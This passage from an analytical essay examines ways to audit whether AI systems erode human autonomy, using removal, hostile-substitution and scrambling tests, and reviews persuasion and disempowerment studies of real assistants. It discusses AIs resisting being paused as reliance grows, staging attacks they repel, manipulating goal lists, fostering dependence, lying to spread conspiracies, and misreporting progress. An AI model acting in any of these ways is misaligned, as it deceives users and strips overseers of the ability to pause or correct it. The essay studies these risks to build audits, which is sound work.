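| Keep ε below a fixed cap at all times | Limited | Not limited | Remains if the cap leaves enough room |
| Reset the relationship regularly | Not limited in general | Not limited | Disappears if sessions are short enough |

The check at release fails partly because he defines it as comparing each message's effect with the person's current influence coefficient. No message's effect can exceed that coefficient, so every message passes. A stricter check with a fixed limit would catch some harmful messages. But a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person was already going to do, and no check on immediate effects would detect that.

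A cap on the AI's influence works better, but something outside the relationship has to enforce it, and it cannot undo harm. Suppose a person's situation can change from good to bad but never back, and a hostile AI has a 5% influence in every round. The probability that the situation has turned bad is about one half after 14 rounds and 92% after 50. Resets don't help with this either, and they do little for someone who begins each session already trusting the AI or who comes to trust it quickly. A cap also limits good advice, and a reset erases useful memory.

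### The same assistant under both measures

Suppose the one-bit agent follows advice half the time, so ε = 0.5, and tells the AI which bit it wants before each step. Its two scores depend on different things:

| What the AI recommends | Capability for 0 and for 1 | Goal-attainment power | Guaranteed chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the agent asked for | 1 and 1 | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Always 1 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.322 bits | 0.5 |
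| The opposite of what the agent asked for | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 bit | 0.5 |

(Goal-attainment power can be negative here because the example counts only the bit at the end of the step. In Heitzig and Potham's full version, every state satisfies at least one possible goal, including the present one, which keeps the score at 0 or above.)

Goal-attainment power includes the help the agent actually gets, so it distinguishes a loyal AI from a hostile one. But with a loyal AI the agent scores 1 bit, the same as if it took no advice, so this measure doesn't reveal the agent's dependence on the AI. Guaranteed power does reveal it, because the agent could guarantee success before it began to follow advice but no longer can, though this measure can't show whether the AI has behaved well.

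According to Oberman, Heitzig and Potham propose a score for an AI to pursue, while he analyses how people lose power to an AI pursuing something else. He adds that their scores could replace his value function, provided the scores never fall when a person's set of possible futures grows.

Neither goal-attainment power nor guaranteed power is enough on its own to test whether an AI respects boundaries. An auditor who measured only goal-attainment power would approve an AI that had made itself indispensable, as long as it had been kind so far. Measuring only guaranteed power would lead the auditor to object to almost every form of trust. For example, a patient under anaesthetic can guarantee very little against her surgeon, even though she chose the operation and the surgeon is doing it properly. Binding commitments should improve both scores if somebody can enforce them, because people can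 plan around them and they rule out some of the worst messages the AI could send.

### The model of the person

Both measures depend on how people would behave in situations that haven't occurred. To compute capability, the AI must predict what someone would do if she had each of a long list of goals, most of which she doesn't have. Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce a convenient but inaccurate model, leading to "wishful thinking". An AI that overestimated people's competence would overestimate their power. To measure Oberman's ε, an auditor would have to know what a person would have done without the advice.

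Somebody must also choose the list of goals. If the list has one entry for "has lunch" and fifty for different colours of lamp, the AI will give more weight to lamps. To avoid this, Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal. Nobody then has to choose a list, but the result depends on how finely the world model distinguishes states. It also brings back empowerment's problem with useless switches, because every setting of the switches becomes a goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that an AI told to maximise goal-attainment power could manipulate the list of goals itself. They don't claim that any of the measures they study is a safe objective on its own.

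Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a monitor that needs no predictions about goals people don't have. It calculates a lower limit on goal revelation from two figures in records of real sessions: how often users reached the goal they were pursuing, and how many of the candidate goals a session satisfied on average, intended or not. With four candidate goals, a 90% success rate and an average of one satisfied goal per session, users reveal at least 1.37 of a possible 2 bits. The limit can also be above zero when users always fail, so an auditor should check the success rate first. The researchers advise against training an AI on this limit because that would corrupt the measurement. The monitor also requires a record of what each user was trying to do, which many users may not want.

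### Changing goals and lost skills

An AI can also change what people want. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability both to set goals and to achieve them, and counts being unable to set or change goals as a loss of control. The two power measures cover only the ability to achieve goals. If an AI persuades the one-bit agent to want a 1, the agent can still write either bit, so its goal-attainment power stays at 1 bit. Its guaranteed power also stays the same, as long as ε does.

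Oberman leaves changes in preferences to future work and judges every loss by what the person wanted at the start. This protects someone whose AI has talked her into wanting less, but it also penalizes an adviser who helped her discover, for good reasons, that she would rather be a nurse than a lawyer.

Relying on an AI can also weaken a person's own skills. A driver who always follows directions may forget how to find her way, even if the AI never tries to make her dependent. Oberman keeps the person's unaided ability fixed in his equations but acknowledges that in reality it declines with disuse. Neither a cap nor a reset would prevent this loss, since a reset can return ε to 0 without restoring her sense of direction.

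A measure of goal-attainment power can miss the same decline while the AI keeps helping, because the driver still arrives. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume a small chance, at every step, that it will stop working, which would give it a reason to keep people capable of managing without it. They also suggest including a chance that it becomes corrupted and starts to reduce people's power, so that their score would account for some of Oberman's worst case. The protection this gives depends on the probabilities chosen. An AI that assumed it would almost never fail would have little reason to let anyone practise.

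## Telling an agent's own protection from protection imposed on it

An agent's safety may come from three kinds of protection. Protection is self-generated if the agent produces it, imposed if another party provides it without the agent's request, and delegated if the agent has requested it and can dismiss it.

A quarantine that keeps an epidemic off an island is imposed protection if nobody asked the islanders, and it works only while officials enforce it. A vaccine also comes from outside, but the islanders' own immune systems then protect them, even after the doctors have left. A hired bodyguard provides delegated protection, because the client chose him and can dismiss him.

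Vaccination also shows that an agent can produce its own protection without having agreed to it. A doctor who vaccinates a patient by force violates the patient's boundary, even though the patient's own body produces the protection.

A single score taken while the AI is running can't separate these cases. Take three one-bit agents that write their own bits. One repels attacks itself, one has an AI that blocks attacks without being asked, and one has hired the same AI to block them. No attack gets through, so all three agents have an infiltration of 0, an A* of 1 bit and an empowerment of 1 bit. The experiment that separated the restored and watched agents made the agent's bit disagree with the AI's copy. It doesn't help here, because an AI that only blocks attacks needs no copy. The agents differ in what would happen if the AI stopped or behaved differently, so the auditor has to change something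 other than the bit.

### Removal

The simplest test is to switch the AI off and score the agent again. With attacks at their usual rate, the self-guarded agent's A* stays at 1, while A* falls to 0.531 for the shielded and restored agents, which relied on an AI.

The test works only if some attacks occur while the AI is off. If attacks occur on average once every ten steps, a ten-step test of a single agent has a 35% chance of including none. An AI that stages the attacks it then repels would also do well on the test, because switching it off ends the attacks too. The score would stay at 1, which correctly shows that the agent doesn't need the AI but doesn't reveal that the AI staged the attacks.

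Suddenly removing the AI's protection may measure shock more than dependence. If an agent can guard itself but stopped when the AI took over, it might need three steps to start again. Its A* per step would then be 0.531 for three steps and 1 afterward. An auditor who looked only at the first step would report a permanent weakness that the agent doesn't have. The delay still matters, because after three unguarded steps there is a 24% chance that the bit no longer matches the original. It seems best to report A* at every step. Warning the agent beforehand would show what it can do with time to prepare, while a surprise test is closer to a real breakdown.

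Help can also build or erode skill, and removing the AI once doesn't show which is happening. If practice halved the rate of successful attacks, the agent's unaided A* would rise from 0.531 to 0.714. If disuse doubled the rate, the unaided score would fall to 0.278. The score with the AI on would stay at 1 in both cases. An auditor would therefore have to repeat the test over months or years and track the unaided score rather than the gap between the two scores, which can also widen because the AI has improved. Each test also lets the agent practise, so frequent testing may slow the decline it is meant to measure.

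Some AIs might block the test. The AI that Heitzig and Potham design becomes less willing to be paused as people rely on it more, so it would tend to block the test for the people who depend on it most. An auditor could prevent this with a switch the AI can't reach.

### Hostile substitution

A hostile substitution test covers the case where an AI does something worse than stop. The auditor keeps the AI's access as it is, supposes that the AI starts acting at random or maliciously, and recalculates the score. Oberman's guaranteed power is a test of this kind, but it covers only the messages an AI can send.

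The results depend on what the AI has access to. If the shielding AI can only block attacks, the most damaging thing it can do is let them all through, which gives an A* of 0.531, the same as switching it off. If it blocks attacks at random half the time, A* is 0.714. The AI that restores the bit can write any value, so it can reduce A* to 0 by writing random bits.

A* is a poor score for detecting some attacks, though. Like infiltration, it does not detect a perfectly regular attack, so a hostile AI that reversed the bit at every step would leave A* at 1. The auditor should either search for the behaviour that lowers the chosen score most or use a score, such as goal-attainment power, that falls when the agent stops getting what it wants.

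Heitzig and Potham use the idea for planning rather than testing, by having their AI allow for its own breakdown or corruption. To cover breakdowns, the modeller adds a probability at each step that the AI stops working, temporarily or permanently. Heitzig and Potham want this probability to be larger than 1 − γ, where γ is the AI's discount factor per step. With γ = 0.99, the first breakdown would have to come, on average, in fewer than 100 steps.

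To account for corruption of the AI, the modeller adds a marker that may switch on permanently. While it is on, human power counts as negative, so the modelled AI tries to minimise it. When the AI plans before the corruption, it reverses the sign of the corrupted AI's score so that the score again reflects the human point of view.

The two changes of sign don't quite cancel, because the long-term score adds up disempowerment over time. With γ = 0.99 and the setting for inequality over time at 1, a constant level of power scores about 6.6 bits below its actual level under a working AI and about 6.6 bits above it under a corrupted one. An AI using the formula as written would therefore rate a corrupted future about 13 bits too favourably compared with a normal one. An auditor can avoid this by calculating people's power under the hostile AI directly.

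The calculation is only as accurate as the list of things the hostile AI could do. An engineer can probably write that list for an AI that controls a pump or a door lock. But nobody knows how much damage the worst conversation could do when an AI talks to people all day, and running the experiment on a real person would be unethical.

### Scrambling

Another approach leaves the AI switched on and destroys information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, wanted to separate information that matters to a system from mere correlation. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that it needs in order to go on existing. The basic measurement has four steps:

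1. Divide the world into a system X and its environment Y, and choose a length of time τ.
2. Choose a viability function, which measures how far the system still exists. They use negative entropy, V = −H(X at time τ). Very few arrangements of a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium, so if its state is highly uncertain, it is probably dead.
3. Scramble the starting conditions by replacing the joint distribution p(x, y) with p(x)p(y). Systems and environments of the same kinds are still there, but which system is in which environment is now random.
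4. Let the real and scrambled versions run until τ, and subtract the scrambled viability from the real one. The difference is the value of the information.

Swapping rocks between fields doesn't make more of them crumble to dust within a year, so information about their surroundings is worth almost nothing to them. The same is true of hurricanes if we move them over a different stretch of warm ocean for an hour. But birds that have hidden food for the winter will die more often if we move them to a strange forest, because they no longer know where the food is. Information has negative value for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it, because the bacterium would do better with no information.

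To find out how many bits matter, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble only some of the information and look for the smallest amount that must be kept to leave viability unchanged. In their simulation, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five places and knows which one contains food, which is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information. It can eat anything within one place of itself, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the far left, at the far right or already within reach. These have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, which gives 1.37 bits of semantic information. Scrambling everything lowers viability by 22.1 bits after five steps, because agents that starve enter a "death" state with very high entropy.

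This suggests a way to notice an AI taking over. Suppose an AI starts feeding the birds all winter. They survive better than before, but scrambling their memories no longer makes much difference to their survival. The value of their information has fallen towards zero, and an auditor can find this out without letting any birds go hungry by switching the feeder off. (Scrambling memories in a real bird or person would be another matter, so this is realistic only in a simulation.)

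Information can also keep a system alive when something else holds that information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the example of an artificial pancreas, which measures a person's blood glucose and delivers insulin. They suggest that one could study such cases through the information flowing from the system to its environment, but leave this to future work. An auditor could try scrambling the information flowing in each direction. If the person's health suffers when she loses information about the world, she is protecting herself. If it suffers when the device loses information about her, the device is protecting her, though often both will be true.

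The restored agent shows two difficulties with the method as it stands. If we give each AI a copy of some other agent's bit, half of the agents will have the wrong bit. Yet across the group, half the bits are still 0 and half 1, so neither the entropy nor the viability changes. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that negative entropy doesn't track identity, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. We could instead define viability as the probability that an agent keeps its original bit, which falls from 1 to 0.5 in this example.

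But then the restored agent has 1 bit of semantic information about the AI's copy, though it would be more natural to say that the AI has information about the agent. The starting correlation is symmetric, so scrambling it doesn't show whose knowledge preserved the agent. They propose that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has semantic information, and on this version the restored agent would score rather high. They also have a version based on the flow of information from one step to the next, which uses the same quantity as non-closure and has a direction. It would suit a device that keeps taking new readings, but for the restored agent the flow is zero both ways because the AI made its copy long ago.

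Scrambling also misses protection that requires no knowledge of the agent. The officials guarding the island don't need to know anything about the people on it, and an AI that blocks every attack doesn't need to know the bit.

### Construction

Research on artificial life has a similar problem with reproduction. In *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, Doubrovinski (2026) asks how to tell an object that reproduces itself from one that its surroundings merely copy. (Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model, wrote the definitions and proofs in this part of the paper at his request.) In one cellular automaton, every pattern, simple or complicated, multiplies because the grid's rule copies whatever is there. In a design by the mathematician John von Neumann, by contrast, a machine reads a description of itself, builds a second machine from it, and gives that machine a copy of the description.

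Watching objects reproduce isn't enough to tell whether a child's parts are built from instructions or copied from its parent. Doubrovinski proves this with a simple model in which each object consists of a tape, such as 10110, and a machine that matches the tape's first few digits, such as 101. Every child receives the tape, and its machine is either built from the tape or copied from the parent's machine, depending on which of two laws holds. Every object in every generation is the same under both laws, so no calculation on the record can distinguish them. An experimenter can distinguish them by changing the parent's machine to 111, because the children will then have 101 under the building law and 111 under the copying law.

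His definition of a self-reproducer also includes the intervention most relevant to protection, in which the experimenter deletes the machine and leaves the tape. If the tape still multiplies, the object's surroundings were doing the copying, and the object fails the test. This happens in the automaton that copies everything.

We can do the same with protection by disabling the agent's own defences while leaving the AI on. Someone who takes drugs that suppress her immune system loses much of the benefit of a vaccine, but a quarantine still keeps the infection away from her. For the one-bit agent, A* would be:

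| Who blocks attacks | AI off | Agent's own guard off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 1 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| The AI | 0.531 | 1 | 0.531 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.531 |

As the last row shows, removing the AI isn't always enough. An agent with two layers of protection keeps its score when either one fails, and the auditor can discover this only by testing both layers.

Deleting part of an agent can make imposed protection look like its own. Doubrovinski considers a law that copies an object only if the object's machine matches a particular key. Deleting the machine stops the copying, so the object appears to be responsible, but the law already contained the key. Similarly, an AI might protect everyone who carries a certain badge. Taking away a person's badge ends the protection, even though the person never produced any of it. Doubrovinski's solution is to measure how much information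 the machine contains beyond what the law already specifies, which is almost none if the key is built into the law. An auditor would therefore need to inspect the AI's rules as well as the person.

The paper hasn't shown that von Neumann's machine meets the whole definition. This remains a conjecture, partly because a simulation covers only a finite number of generations, and a machine may reproduce for a while and then fail. Removing an AI to test whether an agent can protect itself has the same limit, since an agent that defends itself for a month without its AI might not last a year.

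### Who makes the guard

So far, the guard has counted as the agent's own because it is part of the agent. But somebody else may have supplied it, and the agent may be unable to repair it. Some biologists think living things are distinct because they make and maintain the parts that keep them going.

In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (2015), Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio define a constraint as something that steers a process while staying stable itself over the relevant time. *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* gives the example of an amoeba's membrane, which controls what goes in and out. Over a longer time, the membrane is also the product of a process, since the amoeba continually makes and repairs it. A system has closure of constraints when its constraints depend on and help maintain one another. Montévil and Mossio suggest using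 closure to mark the boundaries between interacting systems.

*Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) contrasts cells, which build their own constraints, with cars, which don't. The cylinders in a car's engine direct the expanding gas, but the engine doesn't make them. Candles and tornadoes are less clear cases. According to *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024), their processes keep each other going, but they don't necessarily have closure of constraints.

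This account helps answer an obvious objection to the removal test, which is that every organism depends on its surroundings. Everybody would die without oxygen, so the test would count the atmosphere as everybody's guardian. *A Matter of Time* (2026) replies that autonomy has never meant isolation. An autonomous system takes in matter from outside but itself maintains the constraints that put the matter to use. On this view, an AI that delivers a patient's groceries supplies materials, while one that decides what she eats and when has taken over a constraint. The distinction seems roughly right to me, but it can blur in cases like the artificial pancreas, which both supplies a material, insulin, and controls the dose.

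Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, allow that symbioses and ecosystems might have closure as wholes, although they think closure is highly unlikely outside biology. If a person maintained an AI that maintained her health, somebody might argue that the two formed one closed system that generated all of its own protection. The auditor should fix the person's boundary before applying the test, as with the other methods that merge an AI with its user.

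A system usually either has closure or lacks it, but it can receive more or less help. Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, argues that most autonomy is partial and that a theory of autonomy must measure its degree. He uses N for the number of levels of control that an organism exercises from within. If outside events determine everything a system does, N is 0. A bacterium steers itself by targets it inherited, so its N is 1. An organism that has set a target for itself, for example by learning, has an N of 2. He suggests that integrated information might eventually provide a finer measure, and cites the yeast model from Marshall and colleagues as an example. That measure would show how unified an organism's control is, but not whether somebody else had set its targets.

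Farnsworth's levels help separate delegated from imposed protection. A client decides where she wants to go, and her bodyguard works out how to keep her safe on the way, so she keeps the higher level of control. The quarantine officials decide both where people go and how to keep them safe. An auditor could therefore have the agent change its target and check whether the protection changes with it. If the one-bit agent writes a new bit, an AI with delegated authority should start protecting the new bit, whereas the restored agent's AI writes back the old one.

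### Present, absent and hostile

An auditor could combine removal and hostile substitution by calculating the same score three times: with the AI as it is, with the AI switched off, and with a hostile AI that has the same access. This comparison is a synthesis proposed here, and none of the works discussed above puts it forward. For A*, the results are:

| Version | AI present | AI absent | AI hostile |
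|---|---|---|---|
| Self-guarded, and the AI has no access | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shielded by an AI that can only block attacks | 1 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Restored by an AI that can write the bit | 1 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Watched by an AI that could overwrite the bit but doesn't | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The drop in score when the AI goes from present to absent measures how much the agent relies on it. Any further drop when the AI is hostile measures the harm it could do beyond leaving. The watching AI in the last row looks harmless on the first two scores because the agent doesn't need it, but the third score is lower because the agent can't stop it. If the score is lower with the AI present than absent, the AI is the intruder. This would be the case for the persuaded agent if it kept its bit whenever nobody sent it messages.

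Three numbers are still not enough to establish consent, because an armed bodyguard and an armed jailer who keeps his prisoner safe could produce the same three. Changing the agent's target helps to distinguish them, and so does having the agent tell the protector to leave. A jailer stays, whereas a bodyguard goes and the score settles at the level it has when the protector is absent.

But a protector who obeys both orders may still have started without being asked. A protector may also have permission despite ignoring them, like a surgeon whose patient is under anaesthetic. An AI could talk somebody into requesting its protection, and that person would then appear willing in every experiment. To judge consent, the auditor needs a record of what the person agreed to and how the AI obtained the agreement.

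### An economy that stops

An AI could take over the whole economy, let people forget how to run it, and then stop running it. That could kill most of humanity without the AI entering anyone's body or home, and every measure of leakage could stay at zero throughout.

Only the score measured with the AI absent shows that people are becoming dependent on it. Suppose an economy has 100 essential jobs. People can do all of them at the start, but each year they forget how to do a tenth of those they still know. While the AI works, all 100 jobs get done, so an auditor who measured only the working economy would see no change over twenty years. Without the AI, people could do about 35 of the jobs after ten years and 12 after twenty.

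In this case, the measured harm also depends on when the comparison starts. Dalrymple's limit on harm compares what an AI does with what would have happened had it done nothing. A comparison that starts on the day the AI stops its support shows no harm, because stopping is the same as doing nothing, but one that starts before the AI took over shows enormous harm. The falling unaided score is a reason for concern whether or not the AI ever promised its support.

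Nobody could run today's economy alone, but people can run it together, so the agent to test is the whole society rather than each of its members. A person who can't grow wheat isn't in danger as long as enough others can.

Testing a society is much harder than testing a one-bit agent, because nobody can responsibly switch off AI across a whole economy. An auditor could switch it off in one town for a week, but the result would overstate how well the town can manage without it. Shops would still have stock, and neighbouring towns that still used AI could send whatever was missing. Few towns would agree to a fairer test, which would also cut off outside supplies and last a full growing season.

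## Measures used on people and AI assistants

Researchers have tested real assistants by grading their replies, classifying records of conversations, interviewing regular users, and running experiments on persuasion. These tests are much smaller than an experiment that cut off a town for a growing season would be, and the main ones don't compute infiltration, empowerment or guaranteed power.

### Grading an assistant's replies

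In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) scored 25 language models on six behaviours they expect will support human agency. They define agency as a person's capacity to shape her future by acting on her surroundings.

| Behaviour | A typical test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | A user leaves out information the assistant needs | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | A user with an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, must weigh it against something like money | 42.1% |
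| Correct misinformation | A user sends a paragraph that contains one false statement | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | A user asks the assistant to make a major life decision and plans to act on the answer | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | A student wants guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | A user asks the assistant to be her boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |

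For each behaviour, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate tests from the researchers' instructions and examples, then rated their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 groups of similar tests, and used the most central test from each group. Another OpenAI model, o3, graded the replies, starting each at 10 points and subtracting points for faults on a list.

In one test, a statistics student asked for help understanding why a measure of fit kept falling, but didn't want a direct explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked her guiding questions and suggested an experiment, and scored 10 points. Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer and scored 0.

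Models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, supported agency most overall. They averaged 59.5% on deferring important decisions, compared with 42.5% for Google, 30.3% for Meta, 26.1% for OpenAI and 17.8% for xAI. But Anthropic's models did worst at avoiding value manipulation, scoring 25.1% compared with Meta's 56.2%. Scores also changed quickly between versions. The Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. The newest models in the comparison date from 2025, so the rankings may well be out of date.

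Developers train assistants to follow instructions, which Sturgeon and colleagues think can conflict with supporting a user's agency. xAI's Grok did well on the four behaviours that mostly fit with doing what the user asks. It did worst on deferring decisions and maintaining social boundaries, where a good score requires pushing back. The researchers designed the decision tests to create this conflict. In early versions, the models consistently left the decision to the user, so the researchers added reasons for the assistant to decide, such as the user's stress.

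Pushing back doesn't obviously support agency. A user who asks an assistant to choose, and can ignore its choice, has delegated the decision, but the benchmark treats this the same as an assistant taking over. The researchers accept that some users would prefer a lower-scoring assistant. For example, an experienced user may know that her question is vague and want a quick answer anyway. Heitzig and Potham's score would allow for this because it penalizes delay. In the benchmark, every request used to test clarifying questions lacks crucial information, so an assistant that also questions clear requests loses no points.

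The benchmark's main limit as a test of boundary respect is that its users are simulated, so no real person's beliefs, skills or options change. It also scores only a single reply.

### Classifying real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It counts a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

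In one example, a woman is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest she cares about. An assistant could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above it, or draft a public comment that misstates her view.

A chat record rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly scored the potential for disempowerment. A doctor has this potential even if she always acts in her patient's interest, because she controls his prescriptions and shapes how he understands his illness. This score depends on what happened in each conversation, whereas guaranteed power depends on the worst message the assistant could have sent.

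One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these from "none" to "severe". The table combines the severe rates from Anthropic's summary of the study with the paper's figures for conversations that contained signs of actual disempowerment, such as regret.

| What the assistant might distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
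|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

(The last column can exceed the severe rate because it also covers conversations with moderate potential.)

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In one common pattern, users asked what to say to a romantic interest, received a complete script with instructions on when to send it, and came back for the next one. Some later told Claude that the messages hadn't sounded like them. The users had usually asked for this help, so a rule against uninvited crossings would not have prevented it.

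The percentages are less certain than they look. One person labelled 50 conversations to check Opus's ratings, which matched that person's exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale, since a grader that always answered "mild" would do so in all but the severe cases.

Errors matter more when the events being counted are rare. Opus rated about 1,140 conversations as severe for beliefs, or 1% of those that passed the filter. If it wrongly gave that rating to just one in 200 of the conversations that passed, nearly half of the 1,140 would be mistakes. Fifty labelled conversations are too few to rule that out. The filter also causes errors in the other direction. In a separate check, it removed about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as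 precise.

Disempowerment potential, measured with the same classifiers, rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated. The researchers couldn't tell whether it rose because the assistant had changed, the users had changed, or different kinds of users were leaving ratings.

The results are also hard for outsiders to check. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic and studied the company's own product. In a separate post, Anthropic acknowledges that outsiders must either rely on analyses the labs publish or use public datasets that may not reflect how most people use AI. The company has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude conversations.

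The definition of disempowerment also leaves out most losses of skill. Sharma and colleagues argue that someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS hasn't lost any power. That is reasonable while the GPS works, but their score misses a loss that a removal test would record. They also looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow how anyone's reliance developed. They found signs of severe dependence in about 1 in 2,500 conversations, but they couldn't tell from a single conversation whether the assistant had caused it.

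### Feeling more capable

People who use chatbots every day often say that AI has given them more control over their lives. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 users in New York, Berlin and Singapore for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*. Participants recorded short video diaries about their use of AI, and the researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work.

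Participants described feeling better able to complete tasks, think clearly, manage their emotions, deal with other people and, least often, find their way through institutions. Most didn't feel that AI helped them influence the labour market, the government or technology.

These feelings mattered more to them than the AI's reliability. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors, and it repeatedly told her the work was nearly done. It failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her with much more important things, including leaving a religious cult.

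The study is good evidence about how people experience AI, but it can't show whether they gained any real ability, because nobody tested what they could do. Its participants were enthusiastic users, too few and too unusual to represent people in general. Beacock and colleagues, whose research Google funded, say that some of the gains may be illusory or may come with a loss of ability later. One participant who valued AI's help with data analysis caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum. The interviews measure something closer to subjective than objective empowerment.

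Users' approval and their autonomy can move in opposite directions. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had above-average approval. Approval was below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but this is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret to identify such cases. More worryingly, people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

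In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and more collaborative than people who heard the case against it did, and they also trusted AI more afterward. An auditor who relied on user satisfaction would therefore have preferred the AI that misled people.

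### Experiments on persuasion

Leakage scores miss persuasion because it reaches people through their senses. Experiments can measure it directly by randomising what the AI says and recording what people believe afterwards.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them. The secret arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

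We can convert these results into the bits used for the one-bit agent. If opinion is split about evenly and equal numbers of people get each treatment, a person's treatment provides 0.032 bits of information about her opinion when the shift is 21 points, and 0.00007 bits when it is 1 point. With two groups of 1,000 people, chance alone would produce an average estimate of about 0.0004 bits, five times the true value for the 1-point shift. Percentage points are the better unit here, because a 21-point shift would decide most referendums, yet its 0.032 bits are tiny compared with the unguarded agent's 0.469.

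Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracies, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an open attempt to persuade them. That seems right for people who use a chatbot for other things. The result is less reassuring for people who keep asking a chatbot for political advice, since it would have many more chances to persuade them.

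Other experiments measure what an AI can do when its instructions are to persuade. They work as a mild form of the hostile substitution test, with topics chosen so that a change of mind does little harm:

- **Against experts.** Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI with professional canvassers and world championship debaters in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI was more persuasive, even when the experts chose the issues and did research beforehand. It was also nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations for charity. Its advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster, because experts with coaching could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.
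- **Between models.** Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least.
- **Over time.** *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.
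- **On behaviour.** *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on what people do as well as on what they think.

The results for Claude show why a score for default behavior can't replace a score for influence. Anthropic's models did best overall in HumanAgencyBench, which covers how an assistant behaves by default. In another study, which tested a different set of models, they also had the most influence when told to use it. These results are compatible because a considerate assistant can still have a lot of power over its users, as a kind master has over a slave in the republican account of freedom.

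It is still unclear how much of this influence exists outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of it in the real world, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency could use the technology. Persuasion in ordinary life has to compete for attention, while participants in an experiment have already agreed to a conversation.

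### Persuasion and manipulation

A large change of opinion doesn't prove that an AI has violated anyone's boundary. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. An experiment that records only opinions before and after can't show which one occurred, and the individuality measures had the same problem.

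Some experiments usefully vary the method of persuasion. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. The researchers detected no loss of effect when the AI was not told to persuade and simply provided relevant facts and counterarguments. The effect was clearly weaker only when the AI had to argue without evidence. The AI therefore seems to have persuaded people largely by giving them reasons.

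But the reasons an AI gives can be false. Costello and colleagues found that an AI free to lie could substantially raise belief in a conspiracy as well as lower it, so the truth had no consistent advantage. Instructing the AI to provide only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. An auditor could test autonomy by giving people the relevant facts after a conversation and checking whether they can still change their minds.

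Another option is to tell people in advance what the AI is trying to do. If its influence depends on concealment, a warning should weaken it. In *Just the Facts*, conspiracy beliefs still fell by 9.1 points after such a warning, which wasn't detectably less than without one. But *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), which covers two studies with 3,208 people, reports that a general warning about AI persuasion gave some protection on political topics. People may have more reason to resist an opponent's politics than a set of facts. Resistance after a warning measures whether people want to be persuaded, which is closer to consent than the size of the change in belief is.

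### Taking the assistant away

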